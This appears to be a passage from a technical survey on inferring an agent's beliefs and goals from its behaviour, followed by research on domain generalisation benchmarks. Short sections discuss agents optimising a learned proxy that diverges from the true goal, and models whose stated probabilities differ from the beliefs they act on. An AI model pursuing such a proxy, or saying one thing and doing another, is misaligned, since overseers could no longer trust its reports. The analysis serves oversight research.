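An agent's internal causal model also includes beliefs about what would have happened to particular people. Let $z_0$ and $z_1$ be two values of a protected attribute, such as sex. For people with $z_0$, the counterfactual fairness gap is the utility the agent thinks decision $d$ would have given them if their attribute had been $z_1$, minus the utility it expects $d$ to give them as they are. The agent considers its decisions fair in this sense if the gap is always zero.

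Theorem 5 shows that the gap can lie anywhere between $-m$ and $1-m$, where $m$ is the average utility observed for people with $z_0$ in the same context. Nobody with $z_0$ appears in the data with $z_1$, so the agent could believe anything about that case. If $m=0.7$, the gap is between $-0.7$ and $0.3$. The range always includes zero and has width 1, so behaviour alone can never establish that an agent considers its decisions unfair, or that it considers them close to fair.

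Bellot and colleagues contrast this with direct discrimination, the difference in average utility when someone sets the attribute to $z_1$ rather than $z_0$ and holds the other variables fixed. They prove limits on this difference that do depend on the data. But the limits are always at least 1 apart and always allow a difference of zero, so an agent's behaviour cannot prove that the agent believes it discriminates in this sense either.

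Harm is different. If utility is 0 or 1, the expected harm of $d$ relative to a default decision $d_0$ is the probability that $d$ fails where $d_0$ would have succeeded. Let $m$ and $m_0$ be their observed success rates. The agent's belief about this harm must lie between

$$\max\{0,\;m_0-m\}\quad\text{and}\quad\min\{m_0,\;1-m\}.$$

The formula printed in Theorem 6 is different and must be a mistake, because it gives a harm of 1 when both decisions always succeed. For patients without the drug, treatment 0 works in 40% of cases and treatment 1 in 60%. A grounded AI must then believe that choosing treatment 0 over treatment 1 harms between 20% and 60% of these patients. So we can sometimes tell from an agent's behaviour that it expects a decision to do harm.

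### An agent that optimises a proxy

So far we have assumed that the observer knows the agent's utility. But the agent may have learned a proxy $Y^*$, such as its own concept of a patient's health, which only partly matches the measured outcome $Y$. In the medical example, Bellot and colleagues assume that when $Y=1$, the proxy is also 1 with probability at least $\alpha$, for either treatment and at either blood pressure level.

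With $\alpha=0.9$, treatment 1 achieves the proxy for at least $0.9\times0.4=36\%$ of patients on the drug. Treatment 0 might achieve it for all of them, since the proxy can be 1 even when $Y=0$. The minimum gap in favour of treatment 1 is therefore $0.36-1=-0.64$. The minimum gap in favour of treatment 0 is $0.9\times0.2-1=-0.82$. If $\alpha=0$, both minimums are $-1$ and the observations do not constrain the agent's choice.

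Because this assumption limits disagreement in only one direction, the minimum can never be positive. Even with perfect agreement whenever $Y=1$, no amount of data would rule out a decision. If the proxy must also be 0 with probability at least 0.9 when $Y=0$, the minimums are $-0.46$ and $-0.82$, and more favourable data could make one of them positive.

Friedl and colleagues say this analysis covers only proxies that remain correlated with the true utility under distribution shift. The example is more general, because it assumes only that the proxy and the true utility agree in the training environment, and lets their relation change elsewhere. It therefore also covers goal-environment ambiguity, where two goals have the same optimal policies in training, if their utilities agree closely enough there.

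Behaviour determines even less if the observer knows nothing about the agent's goal or its model of the world. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that the same behaviour fits many pairings of the two. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal under strong assumptions. These include that the agent is optimal, generalises perfectly and can see everything relevant, and that the observer can design new environments.

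### What causal assumptions add

The limits for the medical AI are wide because a patient's hidden type may affect both blood pressure and recovery. If blood pressure and recovery had no hidden common cause, fixing blood pressure at level 1 would give the success rates already seen at that level, 100% for treatment 1 and 50% for treatment 0. The AI would then choose treatment 1.

Bellot and colleagues consider a weaker assumption, that there is no hidden common cause among patients with the same value of an observed variable $W$. Then the only unknown is how common each value of $W$ will be after the intervention. Suppose $W$ divides the patients at level 1 into two equal groups, and treatment 0 works for 25% of the first group and 75% of the second. The second group could make up at most 80% of patients on the drug, so treatment 0 works for at most $0.8\times0.75+0.2\times0.25=65\%$ of them.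 Treatment 1 works for everyone in both groups. The minimum gap in favour of treatment 1 therefore rises from $-0.4$ to $0.35$, which is enough to rule out treatment 0.

The assumption must hold in the agent's internal model, not just in the world. In models A and B, patient type affects both blood pressure and recovery, so the narrower limits would not apply to an AI with either model. Bellot and colleagues suggest telling the agent about the causal structure so that it can update its model, but the observer would then need to know that the agent had done so.

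### Using the bounds on a real system

To compute these bounds, an observer needs to know how every decision turns out in every relevant context, so data from an agent that always makes the same decision in a given context are not enough. The theorems also assume unlimited data, a causal model without feedback loops, and an agent that maximises expected utility. An agent trained never to take certain harmful actions, whatever their expected utility, could behave differently.

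Relaxing some of these assumptions widens the limits. If an agent notices a difference in utility only when it exceeds $\lambda$, the minimum gap must exceed $\lambda$ instead of zero. If the agent's probabilities may differ from the true ones by up to 0.1 in total variation distance, Bellot and colleagues estimate that the medical minimums fall to $-0.55$ and $-0.88$. They sampled random distributions, which can miss the worst case, so their estimates make the agent look slightly more predictable than it is. The exact minimums are $-0.6$ and $-0.9$, because an error of 0.1 can lower each non-zero probability in the formula by 0.1.

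The formulas hardly use the agent's own choices, despite the paper's title. They use the outcomes that follow each decision, not how often the agent makes it, so two grounded agents with different habits get the same bounds. Choices matter more for checking whether an agent is grounded at all. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses them to test an agent's model one transition at a time. Suppose an action leads to a certain state with probability $p$, and the agent gets $n$ tries. The tester offers it a choice between two goals, exactly $r$ successes or exactly $r+1$. An agent that knows $p$ should prefer $r+1$ as long as $r+1<p(n+1)$, so the tester can infer the agent's estimate of $p$ from the value of $r$ at which its preference switches.

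Let $\delta$ be the largest fraction by which the agent's chance of reaching such a goal falls short of the best possible chance. Lu and colleagues prove that the estimate $\hat p$ then satisfies

$$|\hat p-p|\le\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)}+\frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,p(1-p).$$

For $n=49$, $p=0.5$ and $\delta=0.1$, the error is at most 0.044. They also prove that any world model reconstructed from the agent's behaviour will differ substantially from the true one on transitions that do not pass this test. Their certification procedure takes the true $p$ as an input, so it can check an agent's knowledge of a transition only if the tester already knows $p$.

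An observer could also ask the agent what it would do. Bellot and colleagues leave out such evidence because an agent's statements may not match its actions. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) offers a partial test. If the probabilities a model states are the beliefs it acts on, its actions should carry no further information about the outcome. Suppose a model gives two groups of patients the same 30% chance of a disease but orders tests for only one group. If the disease is more common in the tested group, the model must have used information that its stated probability left out.

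Capable language models may be more predictable than in the worst case. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, a game of hidden roles, and forecasts of social science experiments. They used some of a model's answers about each case to infer a single number representing its belief, then used that number to predict its other answers. For highly capable models, this explained 60–90% of the variance. The most capable models remained fairly predictable when Smolin and Wilder fitted their method on two areas and tested it on the third, but weaker models were much less so. These experiments varied the questions and the subject matter but did not intervene on the causes of an outcome, so they don't show whether a model would choose treatment 0 or treatment 1 for patients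 on the drug.

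## Assumptions that are not causal, and what benchmarks show

The impossibility proofs show that a learner fails in at least one of several possible worlds, yet trained models often do well in conditions that their training data did not cover. One reason is that learners are built to favor some rules over others that fit the data equally well, and some of these preferences involve no claim about cause and effect. Another may be that the relation between a feature and a label seldom reverses in practice, so the worlds in which learners fail are rare. Several large comparisons on real data seem to support this second explanation, although researchers disagree about whether the datasets contain the shifts that the theorems describe.

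### A preference for few features

Aaronson and colleagues propose sparsity as such a preference. A rule is $k$-sparse when its output depends on at most $k$ of the input's $n$ features. In the "grue" riddle, the "green" rule depends only on whether the object is an emerald, but the "grue" rule also depends on the date, so a learner that considers only 1-sparse rules cannot pick "grue".

Their main theorem assumes that the true rule $f$ is $k$-sparse and stays the same at test. Let $h$ be a $k$-sparse rule that fits all the training examples, and let $A$ contain every feature that $f$ or $h$ uses. Then a sample of order

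$$\frac{d+k\log n}{\epsilon}\log\frac{1}{\delta\epsilon}$$

is enough to ensure, with probability $1-\delta$, that every such $h$ has error at most $\epsilon$ on any test distribution where the features in $A$ have the same joint distribution as in training. The other features can change in any way. Here $d$ is the VC dimension of the rules available once the $k$ features are fixed.

The result follows because neither rule depends on anything outside $A$. This means $f$ and $h$ disagree exactly as often at test as in training, and standard learning theory bounds their disagreement in training. The term $k\log n$ comes from not knowing in advance which features matter, and it is small, about 41 for three features out of a million.

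However, sparsity can favour the wrong feature. Suppose the label is 1 exactly when two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are both 1, and a third bit $z$ equals the label in every training example. The true rule needs two features, but "copy $z$" needs only one and fits the training data perfectly, so a learner that selects the sparsest rule will copy $z$. If $z$ is always the opposite of the label at test, the learner is always wrong. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because $A$ now contains all three bits and their joint distribution has changed.

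Real images may often be like this, since recognising a cow's shape takes many more pixels than recognising green. According to *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025), research on spurious correlations usually treats the stable features as the harder ones to learn.

When no sparse rule fits perfectly, the guarantee weakens. Let $\mathrm{opt}$ be the lowest training error of any $k$-sparse rule and $\lambda$ the lowest sum of training and test errors. If any set of values of the features in $A$ with test probability at least $\epsilon$ has at least $r$ times that probability in training, the bound on test error becomes

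$$\frac{\mathrm{opt}+\lambda}{r}+\epsilon.$$

This brings back $\lambda$, which nobody can estimate without test labels. In World 1 of the two-bit example, with $k=1$ and the spurious bit matching the label 10% of the time at test, $\mathrm{opt}=0.15$, $\lambda=0.5$ and $r\approx0.46$. The bound is about 1.4, so it guarantees nothing.

Sparsity also depends on which features describe the input. If the features in the pixel example were $x\oplus y$ and $y$ instead of $x$ and $y$, the unwanted rule would need one feature and the right rule two. Aaronson and colleagues partly fix this by counting dimensions of a linear subspace instead of individual features, so that rotating the coordinates makes no difference. But $x\oplus y$ is not a linear function of $x$ and $y$, so someone still has to decide which features are natural.

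One test of sparsity used US census data for 2024. A model was trained on 81,451 Californians to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then tested on 58,797 Texans. A penalty on the weights controlled how many of the 711 columns the model used.

| Columns used (average) | Accuracy, held-out Californians | Accuracy, Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 449 | 87.7% | 86.2% |
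| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

(Accuracy here is the average over the two classes.) The Californian data did not indicate the drop in the bottom row. Models with more than about 100 columns had begun to use columns whose distributions differed more between the states, which fits the theorem. But the sparsest model was far from the best, and identifying the best one required labels from Texas. Part of the drop may also come from the encoding, since a column for a category that occurs only in California is zero for every Texan.

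### Curves that part after the training window

Counting features doesn't help when there is only one input. In the earlier experiment with $\sin x$, changing the input features was enough to make a network accurate outside the training range. Aguilar and colleagues attribute this to what they call a commitment, which consists of the feature map applied to the inputs, the transformation applied to the labels, and the class of models fitted to the result. Infinitely many curves agree within any given tolerance on the training range but diverge outside it, and the commitment determines how the fitted curve continues.

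For example, $x^2$ and $4^{x-1}$ are equal at $x=1$ and $x=2$, and their root-mean-square difference between those points is about 7.5%. At $x=10$ they are 100 and 262,144. The first curve is a straight line when both variables are on logarithmic scales, and the second is a straight line when only the label is on a logarithmic scale. Aguilar and colleagues took noisy samples of each curve between 1 and 2, fitted straight lines to them using each choice of scales, and measured the errors between 2 and 10.

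| True curve | Logarithm of | Error from 1 to 2 | Error from 2 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x^2$ | Input and label | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| $x^2$ | Label only | 3.2% | Over 9,999% |
| $4^{x-1}$ | Label only | 1.1% | 12.8% |
| $4^{x-1}$ | Input and label | 3.1% | 99.8% |

The right choice also had the lower error inside the window, so these data did contain some evidence about which curve was real.

Pretraining can also supply an assumption, which may explain much of the success of large models. TimesFM, a forecasting model pretrained on other time series, continued the sine curve with only 8.9% error and no special features. But when the data came from a polynomial that nearly matches the sine on the training window, the same bias led TimesFM to continue it as a sine, with an error of 99.8%.

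A good feature map isn't enough if the model can't use it. In another test, models predicted how long a planet takes to orbit its star. The training data were 1,881 planets within 0.5 astronomical units (half the distance from the Earth to the Sun) of their stars, and the test data were 481 planets farther out. Kepler's third law is linear in the logarithms of distance, stellar mass and period. Least squares on these logarithms had a test error of 3.8%. A neural network with the same logarithms had an error of 60.9%, and one with the raw numbers had 79.0%.

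Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, describe why networks fail in this way. A network with the common ReLU activation consists of many linear pieces, and beyond the data it extends the outermost piece forever, so it can't follow a curve. They also claim that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if its representation has the same structure as the process behind the data. This seems too strong if the goal is useful accuracy, because an approximation can be good enough for a moderate shift. In one problem, they found that recovering the exact rule determined the answers to 56.3% of distant queries, while ensembles of networks were confidently wrong on them. But those answers are certain only if the model's class of candidate rules contains the right one.

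### A controlled study of the feature map

Aguilar and colleagues used periodic functions of $d$ angles to measure how much a correct feature map helps a learner. The exact map replaces each angle with its sine and cosine. They found that the model must also be able to represent how the angles interact, and that it needs on the order of $4^d$ examples or more. The value of $4^d$ is 256 for four angles and 65,536 for eight.

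They then made the map slightly wrong by using frequencies 10% too low. The error outside the training range rose from 0.008 to 0.258, compared with 0.554 without any map. Inside the training range, the wrong map had a lower error (0.004) than the exact one (0.008), so choosing the map by training error would have picked the wrong one. A partly right map could also be worse than none. When four angles interacted and only some had the right map, the error was between 0.503 and 0.599, compared with 0.353 with raw inputs.

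One remedy is to collect a little data from just outside the training window. Suppose two curves have a root-mean-square difference of at most $\varepsilon$ inside the window and separate at a rate of at least $r$ outside it. On a strip of width $w$ next to the window, their root-mean-square difference is then at least $rw/\sqrt3$. If the strip has width $\sqrt3\,\varepsilon/r$, this difference is at least as large as the one inside the window. In 300 trials with the sine curve, choosing among four feature maps using data from such a strip always selected the right one, while cross-validation inside the window selected it 81.3% of the time.

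The same idea works for images. Aguilar and colleagues trained a network to detect tumours in tissue slides from three hospitals and tested it on a fourth, which stained its slides differently. The probability that the network scored a random tumour image above a random healthy one was 0.998 for the training hospitals and 0.754 for the new one. Converting every image to a common stain, using a physical model of how dyes absorb light, raised the new hospital's figure to 0.984. Standardising the colours of each image did just as well, at 0.987, but changing the colours at random lowered the figure to 0.631. Improving the result therefore required some knowledge of what differs between hospitals, but not a physical model of the dyes.

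None of these feature maps requires an assumption about which variable causes which. The logarithms in Kepler's law would work equally well for predicting a planet's distance from its period. The feature maps are still structural assumptions, because data from inside the window don't show that the same form holds outside it.

### Nine methods on seven image datasets

If ordinary training already has suitable biases, specialised methods should add little, and an influential comparison found that they did add little. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared ERM with eight other methods, including IRM and several that match representations. They used DomainBed, their suite of seven image datasets, and held out one environment at a time while training on the others. For each method and test environment, they tried 20 random combinations of settings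 such as penalty weights. They repeated the study three times and trained 45,900 networks in all.

The results depended on how the settings were chosen. The table shows four of the nine methods. CORAL and MMD both match representations across environments. Coloured MNIST is the benchmark of red and green digits.

| Method | All datasets, settings chosen on training environments | All datasets, settings chosen on the test environment | Coloured MNIST, training environments | Coloured MNIST, test environment |
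|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 68.9% | 52.0% | 58.5% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 69.2% | 51.8% | 70.2% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 69.1% | 51.7% | 57.6% |
| MMD | 66.8% | 69.4% | 51.8% | 63.4% |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under either of these rules for choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did not claim that a larger gain was impossible. They suspected that ERM did well because they gave it a larger network, varied the training images and tuned it carefully. The networks date from 2020, so the figures are useful only for comparing methods.

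The Coloured MNIST columns are more informative than the averages. The researchers say this is the only one of the seven datasets where the environment affects the relation between image and label. IRM beat ERM by almost 12 points there, but only when they chose its settings using labelled data from the test environment. Choosing settings with validation data from the training environments presumably favoured models that used colour. Without Coloured MNIST, IRM's average with settings chosen on test-environment data would have been about 1.8 points below ERM's.

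So the study shows that ERM is hard to beat when mainly the style of the images changes, but it provides little evidence about reversed relations. It also shows that choosing the settings is part of the learning problem, as the two-bit example did for JTT. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz add that every method relies on an "untestable" assumption about what stays the same.

### Causal features on sixteen tasks

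*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) compared sets of features, rather than methods for learning features as DomainBed did. Nastl and Hardt used 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with separate environments such as different states or groups of people. For each task, they drew on existing research to select features that almost certainly influence the label, and a wider set of features that arguably do.

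For predicting diabetes, for example, the causal features included education and past smoking. Obesity was only arguably causal, because diabetes treatment can also lead to weight gain. High blood pressure counted as an effect of diabetes. The researchers trained about 42,000 models with many different methods and compared the best results for each set of features.

- In all 16 tasks, using all the features gave the highest accuracy in both the training and the new environments, up to error bars.
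- In 7 tasks, accuracy also fell significantly less with all the features than with the causal ones. The causal features had the smaller drop in only one task, where the model was simply predicting the more common label.
- In all 5 tasks with clear effects of the label among the features, adding these effects to the causal features improved accuracy in the new environment.
- IRM and four other causally motivated methods, which needed several training environments, never improved on ordinary models with the arguably causal features in the 8 tasks where they could run.

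The causal sets were often very small. The set for predicting hospital deaths contained 5 of 7,491 features, and in 7 of the 16 tasks a model with only causal features did little more than predict the majority label. The comparison therefore partly reflects how much information each model had. But the wider sets were much larger (1,445 features for hospital deaths) and did not beat the full set either. Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random subsets of the features for each task. Only one task, predicting whether students answer test questions correctly, had subsets that significantly outperformed the full set. Those subsets all left out the skill being tested, which is clearly a cause of whether a student answers correctly.

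One possible explanation they offer is that if the environments differ only in how often they contain each kind of case, the best predictor for one is also the best for the others. This is true if "kind of case" refers to the inputs alone, which is covariate shift, but it can fail if the term refers to inputs together with labels. In the two-bit example, the training and test environments both contain every combination of inputs and label, but with different frequencies, and the best rule changes.

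*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) re-examines the three datasets where using all features had the largest advantage. The relation to the label changed most for many features that Nastl and Hardt had called causal, such as race and place of birth in the income task, and barely changed for many non-causal features. The paper concludes that some features were wrongly called causal or that unrecorded variables affected both the features and the outcome. This explains why the theory's prediction failed, but it doesn't help anyone apply the theory, because they would also have to choose causal features from published research and incomplete data.

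They also ran a simulation with

$$y=ax+s\,b^\top r+\text{noise},$$

where $x$ is the causal feature, $r$ contains the others, $s=1$ in training and the noise has variance 1. If the inputs are independent with variance 1, a model that uses everything has a squared error of 1 at $s=1$ and $1+4\|b\|^2$ at $s=-1$. A model that uses only $x$ has $1+\|b\|^2$ in both cases. Using everything is therefore better until the relation changes enough. The equation makes $r$ look like a second set of causes whose effects reverse, so the simulation shows the danger of unstable features in general, whether or not they are causal.

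### Whether the benchmarks contain harmful shifts

On many benchmarks, models with higher accuracy on data like their training set also have higher accuracy after a shift. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line" and often take it as evidence that harmful spurious features are rare. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue instead that the pattern appears because the benchmarks lack the shifts in spurious relations they were meant to test.

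The two-bit example makes their argument concrete. Consider a group of models that copy the spurious bit $X_2$ on a random share $t$ of examples and the stable bit $X_1$ on the rest. Their training accuracy is $0.75+0.10\,t$. If $X_2$ matches the label with probability $\rho$ at test, their accuracy there is

$$0.75+(\rho-0.75)\,t.$$

The models differ only in how much they use a spurious feature. At $\rho=0.80$, they lie on a rising line, with test accuracy increasing by half a point for each extra point of training accuracy. At $\rho=0.10$, test accuracy instead falls by 6.5 points for each extra training point. A rising line thus shows that the spurious feature remained useful after this shift, but not that the models ignored it or that the relation was stable.

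A weakness of this criticism is that if researchers discard every benchmark on which ERM does well, no evidence could ever show that ERM is robust. A dataset with a mild shift is a poor test of what happens under a reversal, but it may still be representative of the shifts most users meet.

Some natural datasets contain reversals, at least in part. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports that, on the tumour-detection data and four of five other datasets, accuracy in the new environment falls as accuracy on familiar data rises. In such cases, the usual practice of selecting the model with the best accuracy on familiar data misses the best one for the new environment.

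An average over a test set can also hide examples on which models that do better on familiar data do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to find such examples. They found coherent groups of them in widely used benchmarks, sometimes covering more than half of the test set. A search for failures will tend to find some, so the size and coherence of the groups matter. MIT IMES's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* explains that the researchers also separated out the examples that models most often get wrong, to avoid mistaking merely difficult cases for spurious ones.

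The choice of method makes a large difference on benchmarks built around a strong spurious relation. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) presents a method that uses several labelled environments and a very small number of unlabelled test inputs. It improved on ERM's accuracy by 38.9% on Waterbirds and 49.5% on celebrity photographs, while most rival methods did little better than ERM and some did worse. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of benchmark disagree because datasets like Waterbirds have a strong shift in a few dimensions, which methods can detect and remove, while DomainBed's shifts are subtle and spread over many dimensions. More data sometimes helps even when the spurious feature is strong. In one version of the coloured digits, ERM trailed a model that saw only grey images by 13 points with 500 training examples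 and by 3 points with 2,000.

With larger models, it is often unclear which conditions are new to them. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) points out that datasets collected from the whole web cover so many styles that they may include the supposedly unseen test environments. For example, a model trained on drawings will do well on drawings. This benefits users, but it comes from wider support, as the theorems would predict, and is little evidence of how the model will perform outside that support.

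Training on varied examples can also help a model handle unfamiliar cases. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), two models that process images and text were more accurate on new types of spurious correlation after training on many other types. They also became less accurate on ordinary images, so part of the gain may have come from a new shortcut.

### From a good record to a guarantee

Both readings of the benchmarks fit the evidence. In most of these datasets, the extra information in unstable features helped more than their instability hurt, so using every feature worked best. The datasets also contain few of the strong reversals that the impossibility proofs rely on. Good results from using every feature under mild shifts therefore don't contradict those proofs.

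Success under one shift is also weak evidence of success under another. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) tested how accurately the language model OLMo2 judges whether one sentence follows from another, using several shifted test sets. After controlling for accuracy on familiar data, it found no clear tendency for accuracy on one shifted set to rise with accuracy on the others.

A good record becomes a guarantee only if we assume that future shifts will resemble past ones. A rough calculation shows how much the record would have to establish. In World 1 of the two-bit example, suppose the next environment lowers the spurious bit's matching rate from 85% to 10% with probability $q$, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Copying the spurious bit then has an expected accuracy of $0.85-0.75q$, which beats the stable bit's 75% when $q$ is below about 13%.

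If 13% of all prediction tasks involved such a reversal, a random sample of 16 tasks would still contain none about 10% of the time, so even a perfect record on 16 tasks is only moderate evidence that relying on the spurious bit is the better choice. The tasks in these benchmarks are also not a random sample, because researchers choose them partly for their public data. Someone who needs good accuracy in every environment, rather than a high average, would have to rule out reversals altogether, which no finite record can do.
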